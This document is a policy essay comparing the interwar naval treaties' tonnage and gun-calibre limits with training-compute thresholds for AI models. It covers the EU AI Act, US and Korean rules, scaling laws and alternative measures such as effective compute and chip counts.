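# Tonnage caps and training-compute thresholds as limits on countable proxies of power

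## What the naval treaties and the compute thresholds limit

In the interwar naval treaties, signed between 1922 and 1936, the leading sea powers limited the size and guns of their warships and, for some classes, the total tonnage of their fleets. Compute thresholds single out artificial intelligence (AI) models by the amount of computation used to train them. The United States introduced the first in a 2023 executive order, and the European Union, South Korea, California and New York have since adopted their own. Some researchers and campaigners want to go further, with an international treaty that would forbid training above a set level.

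Nobody can directly measure the fighting power of a fleet or how much harm a model could do. The naval treaties and the compute thresholds therefore apply to things that can be counted (tons and inches for ships, arithmetic operations for models). Each of these quantities is a proxy, meaning a countable stand-in for a power or danger that can't be counted.

### The naval limits

In 1916 the US Congress authorised ten battleships and six battlecruisers, which carried battleship guns but gave up armour for speed. Japan was working towards a modern fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which its parliament funded in 1920. Britain came out of the First World War with the world's largest navy and a very large debt, and in 1921 it ordered four battlecruisers bigger than any warship then in service. Each programme gave the other two governments a reason to build more. Delegates met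 in Washington on 12 November 1921 to end this competition, and on 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty. Its text appears as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in the State Department's documentary series, Foreign Relations of the United States.

The treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. For new construction, the signatories defined a capital ship by numbers alone, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches in calibre. (These are tons of standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water.) A total limit, which naval writers call a quantitative limit, capped each navy's combined capital-ship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, the British Empire and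 Japan, with France and Italy each allowed a third of the American figure. A per-ship limit, or qualitative limit, restricted every new capital ship to at most 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

Besides setting ceilings, the treaty barred the signatories from laying down capital ships until ten years after the conference opened, with listed exceptions. Britain could build two, and France and Italy could start replacements in 1927, 1929 and 1931. The United States could also finish two ships already under construction. The treaty named the ships that each navy could keep, 18 American, 22 British and 10 for each of the others, and the three largest navies had to dispose of the rest. Existing ships could exceed the size limit for new ones, so Britain kept the battlecruiser *Hood* at 41,200 tons.

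Two treaties signed in London followed, the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* in 1930 and the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* in 1936. The website NavWeaps reproduces both under these titles. Table rows with five figures list those for the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, in that order, and rows with three figures cover only the first three.

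| | Washington 1922 | London 1930 | London 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 6 February 1922 | 22 April 1930 | 25 March 1936 |
| Expiry | 31 December 1936 | 31 December 1936 | 31 December 1942 |
| Parties | All five powers | All five, but only the first three for cruiser, destroyer and submarine totals | United States, British Empire, France |
| Halt to new capital ships | Ten years from 12 November 1921, with exceptions | Extended through 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy | None |
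| Capital ships, total tons | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 / 175,000 / 175,000 | As in 1922, with nine older ships to be scrapped or disarmed | None |
| Capital ships, each | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | As in 1922 | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any Washington power refused) |
| Carriers, total tons | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 / 60,000 / 60,000 | As in 1922, now counting carriers of 10,000 tons or less | None |
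| Carriers, each | 27,000 tons (up to two of 33,000), 8-inch guns | As in 1922, but 6.1-inch guns on carriers of 10,000 tons or less | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Cruisers, total tons | None | Guns above 6.1 inches: 180,000 / 146,800 / 108,400. Smaller guns: 143,500 / 192,200 / 100,450 | None |
| Cruisers, each | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | As in 1922 | New ships: 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns |
| Destroyers, total tons | None | 150,000 / 150,000 / 105,500 | None |
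| Submarines, total tons | None | 52,700 for each of the three | None |
| Submarines, each | No separate limit | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns, with three larger boats allowed | 2,000 tons, 5.1-inch guns |

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but a navy could build as many cruisers as it could pay for. The 1930 treaty limited total cruiser tonnage for three of the five powers and capped the number of heavy-gunned cruisers at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It also extended the halt on building capital ships from ten years to about fifteen.

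The 1936 London Naval Treaty had no caps on total tonnage. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington system, and it did not sign the new treaty. It also did not accept the 14-inch limit on guns, so the limit went back to 16 inches. The treaty still limited individual ships, and it required each party to send the others its building programme every year and the particulars of each ship at least four months before laying the keel.

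All three treaties let signatories escape their limits in some circumstances. A signatory at war could suspend most of its obligations under the 1922 treaty. Under the 1930 treaty, the United States, Britain or Japan could exceed its tonnage limit if an outside power's warship building threatened its security, and the other two could then raise theirs in proportion. The 1936 signatories reserved a similar right if an outside power built ships beyond the per-ship limits. No court or police force could enforce the treaties, and the drafters seem to have assumed that governments would break them if they had no legal way to exceed the limits.

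### What a compute threshold counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, in the format computers use for numbers with a decimal point. A FLOP count measures how much computation was done, not how fast. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's rating in operations per second would be the car's speed.

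The models consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, chips repeatedly pass text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters to reduce it. Developers usually train first on broad data (pre-training) and then on narrower data (fine-tuning). Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, counted by whatever rule a law adopts. Running the finished model to answer a user's request, called inference, also takes operations, but the thresholds don't count them.

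For language models there is a common approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes about 10^23 FLOP. Training a model a hundred times as large on the same data takes about 10^25. One chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 800 years to train the larger model, and ten thousand would need about a month. The thresholds therefore affect only developers with access to a large data centre.

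### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act has the most developed regime, which works in steps. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This threshold is a guide, and the Commission allows exceptions in both directions. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source providers are exempt from part of these requirements.

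The better-known threshold is higher, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a general-purpose model that exceeds it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. *Article 52*, in the same edition, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can happen before training ends. The developer may also argue that this particular model does not pose systemic risk despite its training compute. Unless this argument succeeds, the duties of *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, apply. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

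These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and reported that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 10^25 threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the same threshold.

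The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts at roughly five times the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used that figure, along with a much lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that also used the 10^26 figure, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed that December. South Korea set a 10^26 threshold in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

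| Rule | Training compute | Status, December 2026 | What a developer who crosses it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | In force | Documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Notice within two weeks, then evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
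| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for biological-sequence models) | Revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, adversarial tests and safety measures |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | A public report with each new model and notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days; above $500 million in revenue, also a published safety framework |
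| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California for large developers, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, alongside other criteria | In force since January 2026 | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's life, with results sent to the ministry |
| Proposed international caps | Varies; 10^24 FLOP in one draft | Proposals only | No permission to train, with narrow exceptions |

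The 10^24 figure in the last row comes from a draft agreement published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. The figure is a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so the agreement would forbid some new models trained with less compute than many that companies already sell. Other proposals set different limits, and some would let a multinational research body, or developers with strong evidence that a training run is safe, exceed them.

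### Duties and prohibitions

Every row of that table except the last describes a trigger threshold, a level of training compute above which a developer has certain duties but may continue training. The last row describes a compute cap, above which training is illegal. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looked at the EU, US and British approaches and likewise found that each one attaches obligations to training compute, and none of them sets a ceiling.

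The naval limits were ceilings. In 1925, a government bound by the treaty could not build a 36,000-ton battleship without breaking it, and no filing or test could earn an exception. By contrast, a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 has to notify the European Commission but can continue training.

This difference affects how much we can learn from the naval record about each kind of rule. Under a ban, designers can't exceed the limit at all, so they go to great lengths to get more fighting power out of the permitted weight, or to find a type of ship that nobody limited. A trigger gives developers less reason to stay under it, because all they avoid is the cost of compliance, which may be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. South Korea's fines stop at 30 million won, around $20,000, and California's reach $1 million per violation.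 Sums like these are unlikely to affect the design of frontier models as much as the 10,000-ton limit affected the design of cruisers.

The treaties and the thresholds also bind different kinds of parties. A state that imposes a threshold on a company can inspect, fine and sue it, and owes it nothing in return. The naval powers had to bargain with one another. Each gave up ships because the others did, and each could withdraw. An international compute cap would also be a bargain between rival governments, over a technology that all of them believe matters to their security. The experience of 1922 to 1936 therefore applies most directly to proposed international caps. It applies to the thresholds now in law only indirectly, through questions that any numerical rule raises, such as what to count and when to change the figure.

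The distinction between caps and thresholds blurs in at least two places. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a US proposal of 2024, would have required developers to get a permit before training or deploying high-compute models. If officials seldom granted permits, this requirement would be close to a cap. The European Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market also resembles a cap, although it applies to sale and not to training.

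Under the 1922 treaty, a cruiser that exceeded 10,000 tons was classified as a capital ship, which made it subject to the capital-ship tonnage total and the halt on capital-ship construction. For most of the treaty's life this amounted to a prohibition on larger cruisers, but it worked by classification, as Article 51 of the EU AI Act does. A legislature that starts with a threshold that triggers obligations can later turn it into a cap by changing the rules for whatever exceeds it, without changing the definition.

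The AI rules also apply to one model at a time and set no total limit, and the proposed caps mostly set none either. No threshold in the table restricts how many models a developer may train just under the line, or how much compute it may use across all of them. The nearest naval equivalent to a compute cap is therefore the cruiser clause of 1922, which limited each ship but not the number of ships, although I expect anyone who cites the Washington treaty as a precedent for AI to have the 5:5:3 ratio in mind.

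### How a proxy fails

The AI Act explicitly treats its compute thresholds as a proxy. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for thresholds that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risk, and for benchmarks to supplement them.

A limit on a countable proxy can miss what is dangerous even when nobody is trying to evade it, because the quantity it counts is not the danger itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the case of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When its users set it to look for the most toxic compounds instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Specialised scientific models of this kind can need very little compute compared with a large language model, so a general threshold can miss them. Tonnage caps had the same weakness,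 since two ships of 10,000 tons could differ greatly in gunnery, crew and protection.

States and developers can also work around a limit on a proxy. The proxy may have tracked the danger well until the rule gave them a reason to gain power in ways the proxy doesn't measure. Ansari lists four methods from earlier research by which a developer could reach frontier capability below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model already trained, and using more computation at inference. Navies built ships in the categories that the treaties did not restrict.

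Better measurement or a second criterion helps when the proxy misses a danger, but evasion requires the rule-maker to keep watching and revising, since each new criterion can also be designed around. The EU has some protection against both problems, because the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below 10^25 FLOP, and a developer above that threshold can contest the presumption that its model poses such a risk. The naval treaties gave no one such discretion. Five rival governments would hardly have let one another decide, ship by ship, which 9,000-ton cruisers were too dangerous to allow, and the parties to a compute cap would face the same difficulty.

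## Choosing what to count

Governments that don't trust one another's judgement need a quantity that each of them can count. Before the Washington conference of 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes asked the navy's General Board for a "yardstick" for limiting fleets. According to Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991), the Board, a committee of senior officers that advised the Secretary of the Navy, took capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power. The resulting treaty measured those ships in tons.

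A useful proxy tracks the power people fear, so that a lower number means less power. Rivals can see it, a cheat can't easily disguise it, and nobody can get the power without it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) applies much the same tests to AI and adds two practical ones. A regulator should be able to estimate the quantity before the model is finished, and the quantity should rise with cost, so that a threshold spares small developers. Tonnage met both conditions, because a designer settles a ship's weight before work starts and big ships are expensive.

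These requirements conflict. A measure that comes closer to real fighting power, or real danger, depends on more judgements about what matters, and a rival can dispute each of them.

### Tons and inches

A floating ship weighs as much as the water it displaces, so its displacement measures the total weight of its hull, armour, guns, ammunition, engines and everything else aboard. At a fixed displacement, a designer who adds weight to one of these has to take it from another. Small increases in calibre or speed also add a lot of weight. A shell's weight grows roughly with the cube of its calibre, so a 16-inch shell weighs about half as much again as a 14-inch one and needs larger turrets and magazines. Engine power grows with at least the cube of speed, so a battleship needs about 60% more power to make 27 knots than to make 23. The 35,000-ton limit therefore restricted guns, armour and speed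 together, although the treaty set no limit on armour or speed. The separate limit on calibre stopped a navy from sacrificing armour and speed for a few enormous guns.

Battleships were also hard to hide. Each took years to build, on one of the few slipways long enough to hold it, and then lay in harbours where foreign attachés could estimate its length and beam. A government could misstate a battleship's weight but could hardly conceal the ship itself. Battleships also seemed unavoidable, because most admirals in 1922 believed that only a capital ship could reliably beat another capital ship. Aircraft and submarines later made that belief much harder to hold.

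Tonnage did not measure fire control (the instruments that work out where to aim at a moving ship) or how well a crew had trained. The totals counted a ton of old ship the same as a ton of new ship. Calibre was also an incomplete measure, because a gun that can point higher can shoot further. Braisted describes an acrimonious dispute with Britain over an American project to raise the elevation of the guns on some capital ships, which would have added range without changing the calibre.

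Ships of equal weight could also carry different weapons. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1939) compared two British cruiser classes of about the same tonnage, the older with seven 7.5-inch guns and the newer with eight 8-inch guns and slightly more speed. Torpedoes and aircraft widened such gaps. *The American Fleet*, a January 1930 report in the Post, a New Zealand newspaper, cited a British naval correspondent's figures of 270 destroyers for the United States and 160 or so for Britain, a lead of about 1.7 to 1. The American lead in torpedo tubes was 2,468 to 884, or 2.8 to 1. The correspondent wanted to show that America needed no more ships and presumably chose his comparisons accordingly, but a count of hulls would have missed most of the American lead in torpedo tubes.

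The same cut in tonnage could also reduce one navy's usable power more than another's. In 1928 the U.S. Navy's General Board objected to a British proposal to cut the maximum size of battleships to 25,000 tons, with 12-inch guns. The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so its battleships needed room for enough oil to steam more than 10,000 nautical miles, and enough armour and internal subdivision to survive damage far from a dockyard (Price, 1989, *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*). Britain had bases and could manage with less.

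Tonnage was thus a good bound on what one battleship could be and a poor measure of what a whole fleet could do.

### Training compute

No physical law ties a model's abilities to its training compute in the way that buoyancy ties a ship's armour to its displacement. The link is a set of regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results. These are called scaling laws, and they concern loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A simple form is:

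L = E + k / C^b

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate E, k and b from the training runs. A widely used fit that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 implies that b is about 0.15 when a developer divides compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Each hundredfold increase in compute, such as from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, then multiplies the removable part of the loss by 100^-0.15, or about one half.

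Thresholds are set at powers of ten because a 20% difference in training compute barely changes the loss, while a hundredfold difference changes it a lot. But the constants k and b hold only for a particular kind of model, body of data and training method, so unlike the density of seawater, they can change whenever developers find a better method.

Loss is also only an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower the loss, that a lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and that more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong objectives. More people will also use and rely on a capable model, so its failures will do more harm. Each step has exceptions, and Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk.

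Compute has a large advantage in visibility because few companies can supply the specialised chips for a frontier training run. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest features. A government can therefore watch a handful of firms instead of every programmer. Cloud companies that rent out chips can also confirm how much computation a customer used without learning the customer's methods.

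Chips are much easier to move than battleships, though, and easier to rent through a middleman. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported in November 2026 that US authorities had confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Training is also hard to observe. An attaché could look at a hull, but a data centre training a model looks much like one running a model for customers.

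### How well compute predicts capability

In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed using training compute as a first filter. The compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010. Under their proposal, a developer above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. They argued that compute suited this purpose better than the alternatives because nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. They also thought the threshold would be hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker and therefore less risky model.

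Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite that year. She held that the relation between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast to support a fixed number, and that thresholds would soon be obsolete. She pointed to small new models that outperformed much larger, older ones. One of her examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. The difference in parameters overstates the difference in compute, because Meta trained its small model on far more text. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23, so the better model used roughly a fifth of the compute.

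That is a failure of the proxy, but both models were well below 10^25 FLOP. A threshold at that level would have covered neither, and it was never meant to rank the models beneath it. Heim and Koessler made a similar argument in reply, saying that Hooker had neglected the purpose of thresholds. Her objection is stronger against a threshold that stays fixed for years, and the EU has not changed its threshold.

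Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of notable models, concluded that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. According to Epoch, OpenAI was getting better returns from further training of a smaller model than from a larger pre-training run. Epoch expected the reversal to be temporary and GPT-6 to use more compute again. Still, ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would have put the less capable model first, even though the same company had built both within six months.

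The change also undercut one of Heim and Koessler's assumptions. They had recommended counting pre-training compute alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That was reasonable in early 2024, but much less so once developers began using large amounts of compute after pre-training to train models to reason through problems.

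The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably still worked as a filter for GPT-5. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and OpenAI seems unlikely to have trained GPT-5 with less than half as much. An American threshold of 10^26 FLOP is closer to the range where a weaker model trained with more compute could exceed the threshold while a stronger one trained with less did not.

Compute is an even worse guide to the capability of developers who follow the leaders. ChinaTalk's analysts, who model how much US export controls delay China's access to computing power, caution that the gap in model capability is probably narrower than the gap in compute. Followers can learn from the leaders' methods, train on their outputs or steal their models. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it is a reason not to equate a rival's strength with its training compute.

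Training compute distinguishes the few largest projects from the thousands of small ones fairly well, but it is a poor way to compare models near the line. These errors are tolerable for a trigger threshold, because a wrongly included developer only does some unnecessary testing and a regulator can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Under a compute cap, a rival would worry most about the models just below the line, where the proxy is least reliable.

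### The yardstick of 1929

In the late 1920s, American and British negotiators tried to replace tonnage with a measure closer to fighting power. The Washington treaty had not limited the number of cruisers, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit. Britain had long trade routes to patrol and wanted many small cruisers with 6-inch guns. The United States wanted fewer ships of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. In April 1929 the American delegate Hugh Gibson, in a speech he had prepared with President Hoover, suggested a formula for equating ships of different kinds, which the press called the yardstick.

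By late July the two governments had agreed on parity in "combatant strength", category by category, according to the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, but they had not agreed on how to measure it.

Hoover had already asked for a formula from Hilary Jones, a retired admiral and the navy's main authority on arms limitation. Price gives his answer:

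E = D × A × G

E is the ship's fighting value, D its displacement in tons, A a factor for age and G a factor for gun calibre. A is 1.00 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 each year, to 0.60 at twenty years. Braisted gives Jones's values of G as 1.00 for an 8-inch gun and 0.96 for a 6-inch gun. The 6-inch gun scored almost as high because its crew loaded it by hand and fired it faster, so it could deliver the same weight of shell, and because Jones thought it just as effective at normal battle ranges.

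The General Board disliked the whole idea. It told the administration that a comparison between classes of ship was "unsound in principle", because a navy's strength depends on the tasks it gives each class. It also called the age and gun factors subjective, since they depended on whatever values someone chose. If there had to be a formula, it preferred one without guns:

E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7) / K

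Here n is evidently the ship's age in years, and K a constant that sets how fast the value falls. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, which implies that K is 972 for such a ship (18 × 27 = 486, which is half of 972).

The cruiser *Omaha* entered service in 1923 with 6-inch guns and was six years old in 1929. The Board put its class at 7,500 tons. Jones's formula values the ship at 7,500 × 0.88 × 0.96, or 6,336 tons of new 8-inch cruiser. The Board's age factor is 1 − (4 × 13) / 972, or about 0.947, which gives a value of 7,099 tons.

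| Age of the *Omaha* | Value by Jones's formula (tons) | Value by the Board's formula (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 6,336 | 7,099 |
| 12 years | 5,472 | 6,034 |
| 16 years | 4,896 | 5,015 |
| 20 years | 4,320 | 3,750 |

The Board's formula values the ship more highly for most of its life, then reduces its value sharply. If all ten American cruisers of this class had been six years old, the choice of formula would have changed their combined value by about 7,600 tons, more than one new 6-inch cruiser of the 7,000-ton size then under discussion. Britain's older cruisers would also have changed in value, so the net effect on parity depended on the ages of both fleets. Neither formula included speed or armour, which Price considers vital to a warship's effectiveness.

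The gun factor was hard to reconcile with the navy's other demands. On Jones's figures, the United States would have lost the equivalent of 1,200 tons by putting 6-inch guns instead of 8-inch guns on three 10,000-ton cruisers. Yet the navy fought for months over three such ships, arguing that cruisers working alone to protect trade would need to outgun raiders armed with 6-inch guns. Politicians had their own reasons to adjust the weights. In August the Australian Press Association's *Reduction of Sea Power* passed on a report that the two sides would probably settle their differences by assigning a low value to cruisers meant mainly for policing the seas.

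Hoover used the yardstick at the White House on 11 September 1929. Britain had offered to accept fifty cruisers totalling 339,000 tons, and he wanted to know what American fleet would equal them. The Board's secretary, Captain Ghormley, applied the formula using age and displacement and got twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, the ten Omahas and five new 6-inch ships. Adding the gun factor reduced the new 6-inch ships to four and a half. Hoover asked whether twenty-one, ten and four was the correct result, and the officers said it was. That afternoon the State Department drafted a telegram saying that the Board accepted those figures as parity. The officers protested that they had only confirmed a calculation, and by evening the number of new 6-inch ships was back to five.

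The Americans also kept the values in their formulas from the British, who could hardly accept a measure they couldn't check. Secretary of State Henry Stimson later recalled Jones dismissing the yardstick as camouflage. At the London conference in February 1930, Stimson remarked on its "futility", and Jones replied that it had been meant only for specific programmes at a particular time. The 1930 treaty went back to tons, and its two cruiser totals for Britain add up to the same 339,000.

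The yardstick would probably have failed even with better factors. Britain objected to twenty-one American heavy cruisers largely because Japan would then claim a proportionate number, which would make Australia and New Zealand feel threatened. A formula for comparing two fleets could not settle what a third country would build in response. The formula did help start the talks, because it let both governments accept parity in principle while they still disagreed about ships.

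### Weighted measures for AI

"Effective compute" is the closest AI counterpart to the yardstick. It multiplies the number of operations performed by the training method's efficiency relative to a baseline. If a new method gets the same performance from a third of the computation, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 3 × 10^25. Anthropic used the idea internally in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to retest its models after each fourfold increase in effective compute.

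Heim and Koessler list effective compute as one of the better proxies for risk, but much harder to measure. It would account for the small models Hooker cites that outperform larger ones. But the efficiency factor comes from experiments on the developer's own methods, which are trade secrets, and it varies with the task used for comparison. A method might triple efficiency at programming and do little for biology. A company can make these choices for itself in good faith, but rival governments would have to negotiate them, as the two navies negotiated how much a 6-inch gun was worth, and each government would know its own methods better than the other's.

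A second kind of composite adds the computation spent when a model is used, since a model that reasons at length can solve problems that defeat a quick answer. Because returns diminish in both cases, the natural form is a weighted sum of logarithms:

S = log10(training compute) + w × log10(inference compute per task)

Suppose a model's score is log10 of its training compute plus w times log10 of the compute it uses on each answer. One model has 10^25 FLOP of training and uses 10^15 per answer, and another has 10^24 and uses 10^17. If w is 0.5, both score 32.5. If w is 0.25, the first scores 28.75 and the second 28.25. The weight determines which model counts as stronger, and no single weight is right for every task. Inference compute also varies with use. A developer completes a training run once, in a place an inspector could visit, but users choose how long the model works on each problem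 after release. A regulator would have to assume a typical or maximum amount, and developers would have reason to dispute either.

### Testing the model itself

A government can also drop the proxy and test for the dangerous ability. US federal policy moved this way in June 2026, when President Trump signed an order that contains no compute threshold. Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may ask the government to assess a model during development, and may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order does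 not allow the section to be read as authority for compulsory licences.

The order's test for hacking ability is far more accurate than counting FLOP, because it can cover a small model that is good at breaking into computers and exclude a large one that isn't. The order has no equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons, so accuracy improves only for hacking.

Test results are much less countable than training compute. A developer can work out its training compute before it buys the chips, but it can't know how a model it hasn't trained will score on a secret test. The score also depends on how skilfully the testers draw out the model's abilities, so a low one may reflect a weak test. Secrecy stops developers from training towards the test and stops anyone from reading it as a guide to what attackers need. But a classified American test would be of little use between rival states,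 because China could not repeat it and would have no reason to accept its results as evidence that an American model was below a limit. The General Board's formulas had the same defect in 1929, when only one side knew the values.

### Counting chips

Counting the chips themselves sacrifices accuracy for something more tangible. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued a rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score in this unit is its rated speed multiplied by the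 length in bits of the numbers it works on. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at about 760 H100s, the Nvidia chip that most developers wanted in 2023.

A limit on chip count restricts the rate of computation but not the total. If each of those 760 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, together they need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and under four days to reach 10^23. A regulator can't learn from the chip count which model someone is training, or whether anyone is training one at all. But the count covers inference as well as training, and ChinaTalk considers the threshold low enough to catch large deployments of finished models, including copied or stolen ones. Better training methods don't change the count, although they change what 760 chips can accomplish.

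Chips are easier to count than operations, but officials also have to know who the customer is, who owns the customer, and whether separate data centres share work closely enough to count as linked. WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule doesn't define "remote access". The rule also exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank videos or products for users. This exemption could be large, because the largest tenant of DayOne, which runs two big data centres in Malaysia, is a technology group with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance in ChinaTalk's view. To apply the exemption, an inspector has to find out what the chips are computing, which counting chips was supposed to make unnecessary.

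## Defining the unit and checking what is declared

A limit of 10,000 tons means little until the parties agree on when to weigh the ship. A cruiser with full oil tanks can weigh a third more than the same cruiser with empty ones. A training run's compute total similarly depends on which operations the developer has to count. These rules affect how tight a limit is for each party and how well an outsider can check the declared figure.

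### Weighing a ship without its fuel

The negotiators at Washington could have weighed each ship with a fixed share of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions, such as a half or two-thirds. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the American delegates objected to this because their warships needed far more range to operate across the Pacific than, for example, an Italian ship built for the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted, American designers would have had to give up guns or armour for oil, and their ships would have been much weaker than Italian ships of the same treaty tonnage.

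The delegates settled on standard displacement, which left out fuel and reserve feed water (the spare fresh water that a steamship carries to replace what its boilers lose). It included the full crew, weapons, ammunition, provisions, drinking water and wartime stores, according to the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States. No ship ever went to sea in this condition. The rule didn't entirely remove the American handicap, because the weight of a hull large enough to hold the oil still counted.

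The first American and British treaty cruisers, meaning cruisers designed up to the 1922 limits, carried quite different amounts of uncounted weight.

| Tons | *Pensacola* (United States) | *Kent* class (Britain, average) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement | 9,100 | 10,400 |
| Full load | 11,512 | 14,150 |
| Weight the treaty did not count | 2,412 | 3,750 |
| Uncounted weight as a share of standard | 27% | 36% |

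A limit of 10,000 tons at full load would have ruled out both designs. Negotiators who chose that rule would presumably have set a higher number, but it would still have changed the balance between the two. The *Kents* were 1,300 tons heavier than the *Pensacola* by the treaty's measure and about 2,600 tons heavier at full load. The Americans had argued for the exclusion, yet these British ships made more use of it. (The *Kent* figures probably reflect refits in the 1930s, because before then the ships were 150 to 250 tons under the limit.)

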